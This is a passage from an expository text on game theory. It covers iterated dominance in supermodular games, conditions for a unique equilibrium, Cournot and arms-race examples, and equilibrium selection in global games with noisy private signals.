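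To see why, we can solve the best-response equation for the rival's price. A price p is the best response to q = p + ln(p − 1), which is higher than p when p is above 2. A firm might charge 3 because it expects its rival to charge 3.69. The rival might charge 3.69 because it expects the firm to charge 4.68, which is the best response to 5.99. The chain never ends, so every price in it is a best response to another price that survives.

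All prices from 2 upward are therefore serially undominated and rationalizable, although 2 is the only pure equilibrium price. A cap of 5 breaks the chain because no firm can charge 5.99. Elimination then removes 4.68 in the first round, 3.69 in the second and 3 in the third.

The theorem requires a complete lattice, so prices must have a cap. Without one, the set of prices from 0 upward has no highest member and is not complete. Any finite cap above 2 gives the same final answer, but with a high cap it takes many more rounds to reach it. If the cap is 1,000, the first round removes only prices above about 993. No later round lowers the highest remaining price by more than 7, so getting it down to even 5 takes more than 140 rounds.

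### What continuity does

Vives and Vravosinos still assume continuous payoffs in a general formulation that does not use derivatives. In Theorem 5, continuity ensures that the floor does not stop rising before it reaches an equilibrium.

Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 2, and a player who chooses x when the other chooses y receives −(x − B(y))², where B(y) is (1 + y)/2 when y is below 1, and 2 when y is 1 or more. The best response to y is then B(y). The gain from raising x to x′ is (x′ − x)(2B(y) − x − x′), which never falls as y rises, so the payoff has increasing differences.

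The lower bound on the remaining numbers rises from 0 to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, while the upper bound stays at 2. After any finite number of rounds, some numbers below 1 remain. As long as they do, no number from 1 to 2 is dominated, because of any two numbers in that range, the lower does better against an opponent below 1 and the higher does better against an opponent at 1 or above. Countably many rounds, one for each whole number, therefore leave every number from 1 to 2.

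But the limit of the floor, 1, is not an equilibrium strategy, because the best response to 1 is 2. Once all numbers below 1 are eliminated, 2 is the best response to everything that remains, and one further round leaves only 2. Step 2 of the proof fails because payoffs jump at the limit. The payoff from choosing 1 approaches 0 as the opponent's number rises towards 1, but it is −1 when the opponent also chooses 1.

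The equilibrium at 2 exists despite the jump. A fixed point of a function is a point that the function leaves unchanged, and a fixed point of b or B is an equilibrium. By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, a nondecreasing function from a complete lattice to itself has a smallest and a largest fixed point, even if the function is discontinuous. Lippman, Mamer and McCardle (1987), in *Comparative statics in non-cooperative games via transfinitely iterated play*, use a version of this theorem in which players continue responding to one another after infinitely many steps, as in the extra round here.

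Outside supermodular games, one extra round may not be enough. Chen, Long and Luo (2007), in *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games*, construct a game that needs uncountably many rounds. Two players choose numbers from 0 to 1, but payoffs depend on an unusual ordering of those numbers, in which 1 ranks highest and every nonempty set of numbers has a lowest member. Choosing 1 always yields 1. Any other choice yields 2 if it ranks above the opponent's choice and 0 otherwise. The lowest-ranked number always yields 0, so 1 dominates it. Every other number except 1 yields 2 against the lowest one, so it is not dominated. Each round therefore removes only the lowest remaining number, until only 1 is left.

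Apt's *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* credits Bernheim with a more general result: countably many rounds are enough to find the rationalizable strategies when payoffs are continuous and strategy sets are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded).

### Does the order of elimination matter?

In a finite game, removing strictly dominated strategies leaves the same final set whether players remove all of them in each round or only some. Dufwenberg and Stegeman (2002), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance*, showed that this can fail in infinite games. Suppose a single player chooses a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number. No choice is best, since a higher number is always available. The player could first remove every number above 1/2, since each is worse than some higher one, and then every number below 1/2. Only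 1/2 remains, and it looks like a solution because no other number is left to compare it with. The player could have ended with any other number in the interval by removing strategies in a different order.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by letting eliminated strategies still dominate others. Their rule also eliminates 1/2, because 3/4 is better. No strategies are left, which is correct because the player has no optimal choice. Under this rule, elimination narrows what players expect of their opponents but not the alternatives they compare. Milgrom and Roberts had already defined elimination this way.

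In every game, this rule produces the same result whatever the order of elimination, provided elimination continues until no more strategies can be removed. Apt attributes this to monotonicity, meaning that a strategy that does worse than some alternative against every profile in a set also does worse against every profile in any subset. A strategy that can be removed now can therefore still be removed after others have been eliminated.

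The usual textbook rule, in which only remaining strategies can dominate, is simpler to apply. Crescenzi (2026), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, asks when it gives the same answer. It can give a different answer even when every order of removal leads to the same result. In one of Crescenzi's examples, one player chooses from 0, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, the other chooses from 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, and both may also choose 1. Each receives the smaller of the two numbers, except that both receive 0 if both choose 1. The textbook rule allows only one order, which removes 0, then 1/2, then 2/3 and so on, until only 1 is left for each player and both receive 0. Either player would do better by switching to a positive number that was removed.

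Crescenzi proves that the two rules agree in supermodular games, and more generally in games that meet the ranking conditions of quasisupermodularity and single crossing. In these games, every dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated strategy, which must still be available. This matters when strategies have several components. We saw that a plan with four hours and two units of advertising dominated one with four hours and one unit. If players have already ruled out the first plan for having too many hours, some remaining plan still dominates the second.

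The result also covers the example with the jump at 1, because it does not require continuity in the opponents' strategies. Players who continue beyond countably many rounds reach 2 regardless of the order in which they remove strategies.

Dufwenberg and Stegeman give another sufficient condition that does not involve complementarity. If strategy sets are compact and no player's payoff jumps down at the limit as that player's own strategy varies, the order of elimination doesn't matter. If payoffs are also continuous in all strategies, at least one strategy per player survives.

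If players can choose mixed strategies, dominated mixtures have to be removed separately, because a mixture can be strictly dominated even if none of the pure strategies in it is. In the version of the traders' game with payoff 2xy − x² and efforts 0, 1 and 2, no pure strategy is dominated. But effort 1 strictly dominates a coin toss between 0 and 2, since effort 1 yields 2y − 1 and the coin toss yields 2y − 2 on average.

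Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, prove that eliminating mixed strategies takes at most one more round than eliminating pure strategies if strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous. This holds even though a finite game can have infinitely many mixed strategies. They show that in each round, players need to test a mixed strategy only against their opponents' remaining pure strategies. Once no more pure strategies can be eliminated, the test stays the same, so one more round removes every mixed strategy that fails it.

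### Removing weakly dominated strategies

Players can sometimes get tighter bounds by also removing weakly dominated strategies. When several strategies tie as best responses to the floor, strict dominance makes the smallest of them the new floor. Sobel uses the largest instead, because it does at least as well as every lower strategy against every remaining profile. Any lower strategy with exactly the same payoffs as the largest best response against all of those profiles stays, and the lowest such strategy becomes the floor. Sobel sets the upper bound in the same way, using the smallest of the tied best responses to the ceiling.

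In Sobel's game described earlier, strict dominance leaves the floor at (0, low). Sobel's method raises it to (1, low), then (1, high), and finally (2, high), so only that equilibrium survives.

Sobel proves that in finite supermodular games, the smallest and largest strategies to survive this procedure again form pure equilibria. The method improves on strict dominance only when there are ties. It does not narrow the range of efforts for the traders with payoff 2xy − x², because efforts 0 and 2 are each the only best response to a partner who chooses the same effort.

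Ties are common in games with several stages because two plans that differ only in a situation that never arises give the same payoff. Sobel extends the method to games in which an informed sender sends a costless message to a receiver, who then acts. These games typically have an equilibrium in which messages carry no information. If the sender's message must rise with its information and the receiver's action must rise with the message, the method eliminates the uninformative equilibrium whenever an informative one exists, while strict dominance eliminates nothing.

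The best-known drawback of weak dominance is that the order of elimination can affect the result, even in a small supermodular game. Each cell in the following table lists the first player's payoff, then the opponent's.

| First player's strategy | Opponent plays low | Opponent plays high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Strategy 1 weakly dominates both 0 and 2. If the players remove 0 first, high weakly dominates low for the opponent, and the first player ends up with 2. If they remove 2 first, low weakly dominates high, and the first player ends up with 1. Sobel's procedure removes 0 and 2 together, which leaves the opponent indifferent between low and high.

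Sobel cites a condition from Marx and Swinkels under which the order of elimination makes no essential difference. Whenever one player is indifferent between two of their own strategies, given what the others do, the others must be indifferent between them too. The table violates this condition because, when the first player uses strategy 1, the opponent is indifferent between low and high, but the first player strongly prefers that the opponent play high.

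A second drawback is that weak dominance can discard equilibria, possibly including the one all players prefer. It is also harder to justify from rationality. A player has a reason to avoid a weakly dominated strategy only if they give every remaining profile some probability, including profiles that the next round will rule out. Chen and colleagues point out that iterated strict dominance avoids this problem because it follows from common knowledge that nobody plays a strictly dominated strategy.

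Sobel's theorem can also fail in infinite games. In one of Sobel's examples, player 1 chooses x₁ between 0 and 1 and receives x₁(x₂ − 1). Players 2 and 3 choose numbers between 0 and 2, and each receives x₁x₂x₃ minus a third of the cube of their own number. The highest remaining choice for players 2 and 3 falls from 2 to 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on, approaching 1. After any finite number of rounds, player 2 might still choose more than 1, so player 1 has a reason to keep x₁ = 1. In the limit, player 2 never chooses more than 1, and x₁ = 0 weakly dominates x₁ = 1. All three players choosing 1 is still an equilibrium and the upper bound, but it includes a strategy for player 1 that the procedure was supposed to remove.

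## When does only one equilibrium survive?

A supermodular game is dominance solvable if and only if it has exactly one pure equilibrium (Yildiz 2010, *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*). If there is only one, the lowest and highest strategies that survive each round of elimination both converge to it. A game with several pure equilibria is not dominance solvable because elimination never removes any of them.

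If a supermodular game has only one pure equilibrium, it has no other equilibria, mixed or correlated. This holds whether or not mixed strategies are allowed to dominate pure ones, since that affects only which strategies survive between the bounds.

### One symmetric equilibrium is enough

The smallest and largest equilibria of a symmetric supermodular game are symmetric, so they coincide if the game has only one symmetric pure equilibrium. The game is then dominance solvable, and the analyst can solve one equation instead of one for each player.

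In the logit duopoly without costs, setting q equal to p in the best-response equation p = 1 + e^(q−p) gives p = 2. This is enough to show that the game has no asymmetric equilibrium and that elimination leads to a price of 2. With n identical firms, the same calculation gives a price of n/(n − 1), or 1.5 for three firms.

The shortcut fails without complementarity. Suppose two players choose numbers from 0 to 3, and a player who chooses x against y receives −(x + 2y − 3)². The best response is 3 − 2y, or 0 if that is negative. In the only symmetric pure equilibrium, both players choose 1, but there are also two asymmetric ones, in which one player chooses 3 and the other chooses 0. Reversing the order of one player's strategies would make this game supermodular, but it would no longer be symmetric.

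### Why uniqueness is not enough in other games

Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. But neither heads nor tails is dominated for either player, because each is a best response to some choice by the opponent.

For iterated dominance to leave only the equilibrium, the equilibrium usually has to be stable as well as unique. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, studies games where best responses are smooth functions of the opponents' strategies. If the equilibrium is unique but repeated best responses fail to reach it from some starting point, a continuum of strategies is rationalizable. With more than two players, even a unique and stable equilibrium may not be the only rationalizable outcome.

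If a supermodular game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is stable. Wherever players start, if they keep best responding, their choices after each round lie between the lower and upper bounds set by iterated dominance. If those bounds converge to one profile, the players' choices converge to it too.

### The dominant-diagonal condition

When players differ, the analyst needs another way to show that there is only one equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts use a condition on second derivatives. Suppose each player's strategy is a number in a closed interval, and let fₙ be player n's payoff or its logarithm, whichever has increasing differences. The condition is that, for every player n and at every profile,

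∂²fₙ/∂xₙ² + Σ ∂²fₙ/∂xₙ∂xₘ < 0,

where the sum runs over all the other players m. The first term is the effect of player n's own strategy on n's marginal payoff, and the sum is the effect of a rise in all the other strategies together. The condition therefore requires the own effect to be negative and larger in size than the combined effect of the others. Its name comes from the matrix of these derivatives, which has the own effects on its diagonal.

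The proof supposes that there are two equilibria and derives a contradiction.

1. If the game has more than one equilibrium, its smallest equilibrium x differs from its largest equilibrium z. No player's strategy is lower in z than in x. Let n be the player whose strategy differs most between them, and let d = zₙ − xₙ.
2. Move all players from x to z along a straight line. Player n's strategy rises by d and nobody else's rises by more. Since the cross-partials are nonnegative, n's marginal payoff changes at a rate of at most d times the left side of the condition, which is negative. The marginal payoff is therefore lower at z than at x.
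3. At x, player n could choose a higher strategy, since xₙ is below zₙ. The marginal payoff at x therefore cannot be positive, or n would gain by moving up. At z, player n could choose a lower strategy, so the marginal payoff there cannot be negative. It is therefore at least as high at z as at x, which contradicts step 2.

In the logit duopoly, the cross-partial of log profit is s(1 − s), where s is the firm's market share. The second derivative in the firm's own price p is −1/p² − s(1 − s). Their sum is −1/p², which is negative at every positive price. The share terms cancel because shares depend only on the difference between the two prices, so an equal rise in both leaves shares unchanged. Only the effect of the firm's own price on the logarithm of its margin remains. If the firm has a unit cost c, the sum is −1/(p − c)². The same cancellation occurs with any number of firms, so the equilibrium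 is unique even if their costs differ.

Under constant-elasticity-of-substitution demand, each product's share of spending depends on price ratios instead of price differences. Milgrom and Roberts therefore measure strategies by the logarithm of price, which doesn't change the order of the strategies or the game. An equal rise in all the logarithms leaves spending shares unchanged, so the sum is −cp/(p − c)². With linear demand, the condition holds for profit itself if an equal rise in all prices does not increase any firm's sales.

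### Best responses with slopes below 1

The condition can also be read as a limit on how strongly players respond to one another. If all of player n's opponents raise their strategies by the same small amount, n's best response rises by that amount multiplied by

−(Σ ∂²fₙ/∂xₙ∂xₘ) / (∂²fₙ/∂xₙ²).

The dominant-diagonal condition makes this slope less than 1, so the distance between the floor and the ceiling shrinks in every round. The slope determines how fast it shrinks.

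In the logit duopoly, the slope of a firm's best-response function equals its market share when it is best responding. With prices capped at 5, that share never exceeds 75 percent, so each round of elimination removes at least a quarter of the gap. Without a cap, the slope approaches but never reaches 1 as the rival's price rises, so the equilibrium is unique even though elimination from above cannot begin.

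In a symmetric game with a continuous best response, uniqueness depends only on the slope of the best response at candidate equilibria, the points where its graph meets the diagonal and all players choose the same strategy. If the slope is below 1 at every such point, the graph always crosses the diagonal from above to below. Two such crossings would need an upward crossing between them, which the slope condition rules out, so there is only one equilibrium. If the slope exceeds 1 at an equilibrium inside the strategy range, there must be another equilibrium on each side. Vives accordingly associates multiple equilibria with strong complementarities.

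A best response can rise steeply away from the diagonal without creating a second equilibrium. Suppose two players choose numbers from 0 to 4, and each player's best response is 2.5 if the other chooses less than 1 and 3 otherwise. The best response jumps at 1, but the first round of elimination leaves only the numbers from 2.5 to 3, and the second leaves only 3.

When two players have different best responses, whether only one equilibrium survives depends on the product of the slopes. Suppose one player's slope is 2 and the other's is 0.3. The dominant-diagonal condition fails for the first player, but a change of 1 in that player's strategy changes the other's best response by 0.3, which in turn changes the first player's by only 0.6. Measuring the first player's strategy in units three times as large turns the slopes into 0.67 and 0.9, and the condition holds. The condition may therefore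 fail only because of the choice of units.

### The arms race

In Milgrom and Roberts's arms race, a country's payoff from arms x against a rival's y is B(x − y) − C(x). The second derivative with respect to x is B″(x − y) − C″(x), and the cross-partial is −B″(x − y). Their sum is −C″(x), because an equal increase in both arsenals leaves the lead unchanged. The game therefore has a unique equilibrium if the marginal cost of arms is strictly increasing.

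With B(z) = 10z − z² as before, arsenals between 0 and 5, and C(x) = 2x², the best response to y is (5 + y)/3. Elimination narrows the range from 0–5 to 1.67–3.33, then 2.22–2.78, then 2.41–2.59, and eventually leaves only 2.5. We can also find this equilibrium from symmetry. With equal arsenals the lead is zero, so B′(0) = C′(x), or 10 = 4x, which gives x = 2.5.

If each unit of arms costs 10 regardless of how many a country buys, C″ is zero and the condition fails. Each country's best response is then to match its rival exactly. Any level from 0 to 5 is an equilibrium if both countries choose it, and iterated dominance eliminates no strategies.

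Milgrom and Roberts extend the race to infinitely many periods. Each country commits at the start to a plan for its whole future stock of arms, a fraction δ of which wears out each period. The marginal cost of investment now rises with the amount invested in a period. At a symmetric equilibrium, a unit bought today adds B′(0) to the benefit this period, (1 − δ)B′(0) next period, and so on. If β is the factor by which the countries discount each further period, investment I must satisfy

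C′(I) = B′(0) / (1 − β(1 − δ)).

When marginal cost is strictly increasing, only one level of investment solves this equation, and it is the same in every period. The game therefore has one symmetric equilibrium and is dominance solvable, even though each strategy is an infinite list of numbers.

This argument requires ordering the plans by stocks of arms. A larger stock in one period makes it cheaper to reach a larger stock in the next, so stocks in neighbouring periods are complements. Investments in different periods are substitutes, since each adds to the later stock and B is concave. The game is therefore not supermodular if plans are ordered by investment.

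### A search game where elimination from below fails

Suppose two traders choose search efforts between 0 and 4, and trader i receives xᵢxⱼ − xᵢ³/3. This is a case of Milgrom and Roberts's version of Diamond's search model. The marginal payoff is xⱼ − xᵢ², so trader i's best response is the square root of xⱼ. If xⱼ is 0, the best response is also 0. Zero effort by both traders is therefore an equilibrium, and the floor, which starts there, never rises.

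The ceiling does fall.

| Round | Lowest surviving effort | Highest surviving effort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.09 |

Elimination from above approaches 1, which is also an equilibrium effort. Every effort x between 0 and 1 survives because it is the best response to x², which is also between 0 and 1. The payoff's second derivative with respect to the player's own effort is −2xᵢ and its cross-partial is 1, so the dominant-diagonal condition fails for efforts up to 1/2.

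A small incentive to search alone is enough to remove the equilibrium at zero. If a trader earns an extra 0.01 per unit of effort even when the partner is idle, the best response becomes the square root of xⱼ + 0.01. Elimination from below then raises the lower bound on effort to 0.10, 0.33, 0.58, 0.77 and so on, and the upper and lower bounds both converge to about 1.01. Private information about payoffs can have a similar effect.

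### What a favourable change does

A change that makes higher strategies more attractive never lowers the smallest or largest equilibrium, even when elimination leaves several (Milgrom and Roberts, Theorem 6). How far it raises them depends on how strongly players respond to one another.

Let the value of a match in the search game be θ, so that trader i receives θxᵢxⱼ − xᵢ³/3. In equilibrium, both traders choose effort 0 or both choose θ. If θ rises from 1 to 2, the smallest equilibrium stays at 0 and the largest rises from 1 to 2. A trader who expects the partner to stay at 1 would raise effort only to 1.41. If both do so, each then raises effort to 1.68, then 1.83, and so on toward 2.

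Vives gives a formula for this multiplier in symmetric games. The effect of a small change on a stable equilibrium equals its direct effect on the best response divided by 1 minus the slope of the best response. For the largest equilibrium at θ = 1, both the direct effect and the slope are 1/2, so the full effect is 1, twice the direct effect.

Equilibria between the bounds can move the other way, as Yildiz shows with another version of Diamond's model. Each trader chooses an effort x between 0 and 1 and receives θxg(y) − x²/2, where y is the others' average effort and g is increasing. For example, g could be the S-shaped curve g(y) = 3y² − 2y³. The best response is θg(y), or 1 if θg(y) exceeds 1.

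| Value of a match θ | Smallest equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Largest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

A more valuable match lowers the middle equilibrium from 0.67 to 0.50, but this decrease is a poor predictor of what players would do. Traders who were at 0.67 would not move to 0.50. Their best response to 0.67 is now 0.74, and repeated best responses raise their efforts to 0.83, then 0.93, and toward 1. Vives and Vravosinos note that, in general, repeated best responses from any old equilibrium lead to a new one that is at least as high. They also cite Echenique's result that an equilibrium is unstable if it changes continuously with the parameter but does not rise.

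### Which equilibrium players prefer

Theorem 7 is the welfare ranking mentioned earlier, and its proof is short. Let x and z be two equilibria with z higher, and write −n for everyone except player n. If player n benefits when the others raise their strategies, then

fₙ(zₙ, z₋ₙ) ≥ fₙ(xₙ, z₋ₙ) ≥ fₙ(xₙ, x₋ₙ).

The first inequality holds because zₙ is a best response to z₋ₙ, and the second because the others' strategies are higher in z. We need only check that a player who chooses the lowest strategy is not hurt when the others choose higher ones, because increasing differences then imply the same for all the player's higher strategies. The condition holds in the search game because an idle trader receives zero whatever the partner does.

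The best equilibrium is not necessarily the best outcome. In the search game with θ = 1, each trader receives 2/3 when both choose 1, but would receive 4/3 if both chose 2. Both choosing 2 is not an equilibrium, because each trader ignores the benefit that extra effort brings to the partner, and so the best response to 2 is only 1.41.

If every player loses when the others choose higher strategies, the ranking reverses and all players prefer the smallest equilibrium. In the arms race with a constant cost of 10 per unit, it is an equilibrium for both countries to hold no arms and also for both to hold 5 units. Neither country gains a lead in either case, so each receives 0 in the first and −50 in the second.

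Players may also share one payoff, as a firm's managers do in another of Milgrom and Roberts's examples. The profile that maximises this payoff is then an equilibrium. If it is the only equilibrium, elimination leads the managers to it even without explicit coordination. If there are several, the managers can get stuck at a worse one, where no manager can raise the firm's profit by acting alone.

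### Two Cournot firms

When strategies are substitutes, a game can have only one equilibrium even though iterated dominance leaves other strategies. Suppose firms have no costs, each chooses an output between 0 and 1, and the price is 1 minus total output. We allow negative prices to keep the formula simple. A firm that produces q while its rivals produce Q in total earns q(1 − q − Q), so its best response is (1 − Q)/2, or 0 if Q exceeds 1.

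With two firms, reversing the order of firm 2's outputs makes the game supermodular. The lowest strategy firm 1 can face is then firm 2's largest output. The game has only one equilibrium, in which each firm produces 1/3, so iterated dominance must lead to it.

| Round | Surviving outputs with two firms | Surviving outputs with three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
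| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.313 to 0.375 | 0 to 0.5 |

With two firms, the upper bound on output falls in odd rounds and the lower bound rises in even rounds, as Battigalli (2023) shows in *Rationalizability*. A firm has to know that its rival won't produce too much before it can rule out producing too little.

Reversing an order also affects the welfare comparison. In the reversed game, firm 1 benefits when firm 2 moves up, because firm 2 then produces less. Firm 2 loses when firm 1 moves up. If the game has several equilibria, the best one for one firm is the worst for the other. Milgrom and Roberts apply this to two oil companies with neighbouring tracts, each of which would like to wait and learn from the other's exploratory well. Each company prefers the equilibrium in which the other drills early most often.

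### Three or more Cournot firms

With three firms, reversing orders no longer makes the game supermodular. The equilibrium is still unique, with each firm producing 1/4. But after the first round of elimination, a firm's two rivals may together produce anything from 0 to 1. Every output from 0 to 1/2 is the best response to some total in that range, so no further outputs are eliminated.

Bernheim found this result for three or more firms and noted that extreme outputs depend on extreme, perhaps improbable, conjectures. With three firms, one may produce nothing because it expects each rival to produce 1/2, and each rival may produce 1/2 because it expects the other two firms to produce nothing. This reasoning fails with two firms, because a firm would produce nothing only if it expected its rival to produce 1, and the first round eliminates an output of 1.

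With three or more firms, iterated dominance still doesn't single out the equilibrium when there is a constant unit cost c below 1. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on imperfect competition, every output from 0 to the monopoly level (1 − c)/2 survives, although in the only equilibrium each of n firms produces (1 − c)/(n + 1).

Uniqueness and dominance solvability depend on different slopes here. A firm reduces its output by half a unit when its rivals' total rises by one unit. According to Vives and Vravosinos, a game like this one, in which a player's payoff depends only on the player's own strategy and the total, has a unique equilibrium if best responses are continuous and fall with the others' total, with a slope that stays above −1. A slope of −1/2 satisfies this condition for any number of firms. Elimination, however, depends on what happens when every rival's output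 changes at once. With one rival, the range of best responses is half as wide as the range of the rival's outputs. With two rivals, it is as wide as the range of each rival's outputs, so elimination stops narrowing it.

Repeated best responses also fail to converge. If all three firms produce q, each responds with 1/2 − q, so their outputs alternate between 0.2 and 0.3 if they start at either. *A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (2007) proves that a game with strategic substitutes is dominance solvable if and only if applying the best response twice leaves only one profile unchanged. Applying it once reverses the order of profiles, so applying it twice preserves the order, as a single step does in a supermodular game. With two Cournot firms, two steps take a common output q to (1 + q)/4, which equals q only at 1/3. With three, two steps return every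 common output from 0 to 1/2 to itself, so the game is not dominance solvable.

These results assume that demand stays fixed as firms enter. In *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, Borgers and Janssen (1995) instead let the number of consumers grow with the number of firms, and assume that marginal cost rises with output. They find that large markets are dominance solvable if and only if the competitive price is stable under the cobweb process, in which firms choose their supply expecting the last price to continue.

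For example, suppose N firms face a price of 1 minus their average output. If producing q costs q², a firm that expects price p supplies p/2, so the next price is 1 − p/2. Prices converge to 2/3, and the game is dominance solvable for any number of firms. If producing q costs q²/4, the firm supplies 2p, and the next price is 1 − 2p, or 0 if that is negative. Prices swing ever more widely around 1/3. The game is dominance solvable with up to five firms, but with six or more, every output from 0 to the monopoly level survives.

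## How can private information make dominance select one equilibrium?

In games with several equilibria, elimination stops before it reaches a single outcome. So far, players have known at least their own payoffs exactly. In a global game, payoffs depend on an uncertain state of the world, which each player observes with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced these games and showed that even a tiny error can let elimination continue until one outcome remains.

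### An investment game

Two players each decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while a player who doesn't invest gets 0. The other player's investment adds 1 to the gain from investing, so the game has increasing differences. If both players know θ, investing is dominant when θ is above 1 and not investing is dominant when θ is below 0. These ranges are called dominance regions. When θ is between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which both players invest and another in which neither does, and eliminating dominated strategies removes nothing.

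Now suppose that player i sees only a signal xᵢ = θ + εᵢ. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that every value of θ is equally likely beforehand. A player with signal x then expects both θ and the other player's signal to be x on average. Given x, the other's signal has standard deviation √2σ because it differs from x by two independent errors.

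A strategy now specifies an action for every signal. One strategy is higher than another if it prescribes investing at every signal where the other does, and the game is supermodular in this order. To eliminate strategies, we compare the two actions at each signal against the other player's remaining strategies.

Let σ be 0.1. In the first round, a player with a signal below 0 rules out investing, and a player with a signal above 1 rules out not investing. In the second round, a player with a signal of 0.1 also rules out investing. This player would invest if the other were certain to do so, but there is a 24 percent chance that the other's signal is below 0, in which case the other won't invest. The expected payoff from investing is therefore at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14.

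More generally, if the other player never invests at signals below k, a player with signal x can expect at most

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ))

from investing, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The value of x that makes this zero is the next lower bound. The upper bound falls in the same way.

| Round | Players do not invest below | Players invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
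| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A bound can converge to k only if a player with signal k is indifferent between investing and not investing when the other player invests at signals above k and not at signals below k. The player with signal k thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below k, and so expects a payoff of k − 1/2 from investing. This payoff is zero only at k = 1/2, so both bounds converge to 1/2.

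The limit is the same for every σ, but convergence is slower when σ is smaller. Near 1/2, each round removes about 26 percent of the remaining distance when σ is 0.1, and only about 3 percent when σ is 0.01. More precise signals thus require longer chains of reasoning about the other player. Morris and Shin point out that a player can reach the same choice more simply by estimating θ from the signal, assuming the other player is equally likely to invest or not, and choosing the better action.

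Small errors matter because they prevent common knowledge. Suppose σ is 0.01 and both signals are 0.5. Each player is at least 90 percent sure that θ is positive, at least 90 percent sure that both players are this sure, and so on. This holds for 27 levels but not for 28. However small the errors are, it fails at some level.

The selected outcome can be inefficient. Both players gain from joint investment whenever θ is positive, but they almost never invest if θ is between 0 and 1/2 and the errors are small.

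### Assumptions about the prior and the noise

Each elimination needs a dominance region to start from. If θ can only lie between 0.2 and 0.8, no signal makes either action dominant, and always investing and never investing are both equilibria. If θ can exceed 1 but never fall below 0, the elimination from above still starts, but always investing is also an equilibrium. The extreme values can be very unlikely, as long as the players consider them possible.

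The uniform prior over all real numbers has infinite total mass, so it is not a probability distribution, but a player who has seen a signal still has well-defined beliefs. With this prior, and payoffs that depend on a player's own signal instead of θ, Morris and Shin prove that only one strategy survives iterated dominance, whatever the size and distribution of the errors. The one exception to uniqueness is at the threshold, where either action may be optimal.

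For other priors, the result holds as the errors become small, provided the prior has a smooth, positive density and the errors have a finite mean. A player with a precise signal considers only a narrow range of θ, over which a smooth prior is almost flat, so any surviving strategy must switch close to the same threshold. The prior and the distribution of errors must also be common knowledge, even though θ is not.

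### Larger groups

The threshold is still 1/2 in a large population where investing yields θ − 1 plus the share of others who invest. A player's signal gives no information about its rank among everyone's signals, so a player whose signal is at the threshold considers every share of investors from 0 to 1 equally likely and expects a share of 1/2. If investing instead yields θ when at least 80 percent of the others invest and θ − 1 otherwise, that player sees a 20 percent chance that enough others will invest, and the threshold rises to 0.8.

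*Multiple equilibria?*, a review by Anand and König (2026), describes how economists use such models to study bank runs, currency attacks and government debt crises. Bank runs violate increasing differences, however. Once a bank is sure to fail, each further withdrawal leaves less for the other depositors who are withdrawing, so the gain from withdrawing falls as more people do it. Morris and Shin report that Goldstein and Pauzner still proved that the equilibrium is unique when errors are uniformly distributed. For a wider class of error distributions, single crossing guarantees that there is only one threshold equilibrium, but it does not rule out equilibria of other kinds.

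Equilibrium selection can also change the best policy. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) considers a project that succeeds only if two players both participate. Suppose success is worth 10 to each, participation costs each 6, and a planner wants both to participate whenever staying out pays less than 0. With known payoffs, the planner must subsidize one player by 6 to rule out the equilibrium in which both stay out. In the global game, each player only has to be willing to participate when the other has a 50% chance of participating, so a subsidy of 6 − 10/2 = 1 to each is enough.

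### From two actions to many

Carlsson and van Damme proved that in two-player games with two actions each, elimination selects the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors vanish. Suppose player i is indifferent between the two actions when the other player chooses the high action with probability pᵢ. The high equilibrium is risk dominant if p₁ + p₂ is below 1, and the low one is if the sum is above 1. In the investment game, both probabilities are 1 − θ, so investing is risk dominant when θ exceeds 1/2.

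Oyama's lecture slides *Global Games* (2024) give a short proof for a uniform prior. Let t₁ and t₂ be the players' thresholds. If player 1, with signal t₁, thinks player 2's signal exceeds t₂ with probability q, then player 2, with signal t₂, thinks player 1's signal exceeds t₁ with probability 1 − q, because both probabilities come from the same distribution of the difference between the errors in the two signals. Each player is indifferent at their threshold, so q = p₁ and 1 − q = p₂. The players therefore switch where p₁ + p₂ = 1.

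In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extend uniqueness to any number of players and actions. They assume that payoffs have increasing differences at every θ and are continuous in θ, and that a higher θ strictly increases the gain from a higher action. They also assume that the lowest action is dominant when θ is low enough and the highest action is dominant when θ is high enough. As the errors vanish, only one strategy profile survives iterated dominance, except at a few values of θ where actions jump. At every other θ, the actions in this profile form a Nash equilibrium of the game with known payoffs.

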